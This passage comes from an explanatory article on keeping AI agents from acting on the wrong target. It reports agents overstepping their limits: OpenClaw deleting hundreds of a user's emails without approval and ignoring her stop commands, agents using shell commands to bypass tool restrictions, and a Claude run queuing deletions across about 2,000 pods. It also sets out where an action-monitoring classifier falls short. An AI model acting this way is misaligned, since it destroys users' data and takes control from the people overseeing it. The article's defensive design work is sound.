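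The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This makes the classifier harder to manipulate, whether by the agent or by hostile text in a file. But without the tool results, it can't tell whether the agent found the job ID `abc123` in a search or made it up. By default, it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so it can block the cancellation without knowing whether the agent picked the right job.

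In Anthropic's tests, the classifier in auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a branch's history.

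Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous whatever they acted on, so the result is little evidence of how well auto mode catches wrong targets, such as an email to the wrong Alex that looks like any other email. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An instruction that disappeared

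In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This setup had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without her approval.

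In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her original instruction. Her screenshots, which Willison describes, show that she repeatedly told the agent to stop between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on, with comments in its commands about looping until it had cleared "everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

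The explanation of the cause is Yue's own. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored messages that arrived afterwards. Perhaps the program didn't pass new messages to the model until the current run finished, though this is a guess.

Other users have lost instructions in the same way. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which compaction had removed an instruction from the agent's context, and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that had been removed from its context.

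### Enforcing the step in the tool

Yue's instruction to wait existed only as text in the model's context. A mail server could have enforced the same rule like this:

1. The agent calls `delete_emails` with a list of message IDs.
2. The server deletes nothing. It stores the list and tells the agent that the request is waiting for approval.
3. The server looks up the messages and shows the user how many there are, with their senders and subjects.
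4. The user approves the request in her mail app.
5. The server deletes the messages on the stored list and no others.

The server enforces this rule, so it still applies if compaction removes it from the model's context. The approval also has to reach the server without passing through the agent. In the two-step deletion proposed after the PocketOS incident, an agent could send back the token itself. An agent that controls the user's browser could also click the approval button, so the button is safest on a device the agent can't reach.

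Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, item and recipient shown on the screen, and checking again if any of them changes. Otherwise the agent might send Kumar an email that the user approved for Chen.

The check also has to cover every route to the target. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, shell commands bypassed restrictions that applied only to an agent's built-in tools. If the agent had Yue's mail password, it could delete messages through another program without approval, much as PocketOS's agent used a route with no approval step.

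### Fewer prompts, and ways to undo

If every call needs approval, people stop reading the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and potential damage. The system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the harmless ones and asks a person to approve only the rest. Developers can shrink that last group by making more actions reversible.

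*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested 48 people on multi-step agent tasks. Confirming at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check on the target can also stop later steps from building on a mistake, as they did when agents linked a help article to the wrong incident. Some products have the user approve a whole plan instead, but a plan that says "email Alex" is as ambiguous as the request. The plan should give the person's full name and email address.

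For email, an agent can write a draft and leave the user to send it, so she sees the recipient's full name before the message goes out. But the draft folder can become another queue of prompts, and if she sends 40 drafts in a row, she will probably read the last ones less carefully.

Delayed sending keeps a message on the server for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it. The hospital studies suggest that this could catch many errors, since clinicians noticed and retracted thousands of wrong-patient orders within minutes. But those clinicians could see which patient they had ordered for. A user who reads "I've sent that email to Alex" can't tell that it went to the wrong Alex, so the notice has to identify the recipient more fully, for example as "Alex Kumar, customer success". If the agent works overnight, the delay also has to last until the user is back and can read the notice.

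Soft deletion marks a record as deleted but keeps it for a set period, such as 30 days. In 40% of Zhong and colleagues' reports where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover what they had lost. Among the reports where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later, so a recovery period would give most people time to act. The agent must not be able to empty the recycle bin or shorten the period, or it could make the deletion permanent while tidying up.

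Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that applies the same idea to all of an agent's changes. The agent works as usual, but its edits and deletions go into a temporary layer. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of changed files and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can also inspect the effect of each command and go back to an earlier state. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

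The list helps users catch wrong targets because it names the files that changed. A user who asked the agent to delete an old launch plan would see which plan it had chosen. She could still miss one wrong file in a list of 200. Undoing changes also can't recall an email or take back a password the agent has already read, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files.

Limits on bulk actions reduce the damage when nobody is watching. A mail server could let an agent delete 20 messages per session and require approval for more. The limit has to cover the whole session because an agent can delete messages one at a time in a loop. With this limit, Yue would have lost at most 20 emails before the server required her approval. Anthropic reports a larger case in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that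 would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of training work. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

A single confirmation prompt can cover a large, legitimate batch if the server lists unusual items first. For a request to delete 40 expired coupons, those would include any coupon that a customer used yesterday or that expires next year. A batch limit of 20 items doesn't prevent a single email from going to the wrong Alex. Preventing that mistake requires a prompt showing the recipient's full name, or a delay before sending that is long enough for the user to notice.
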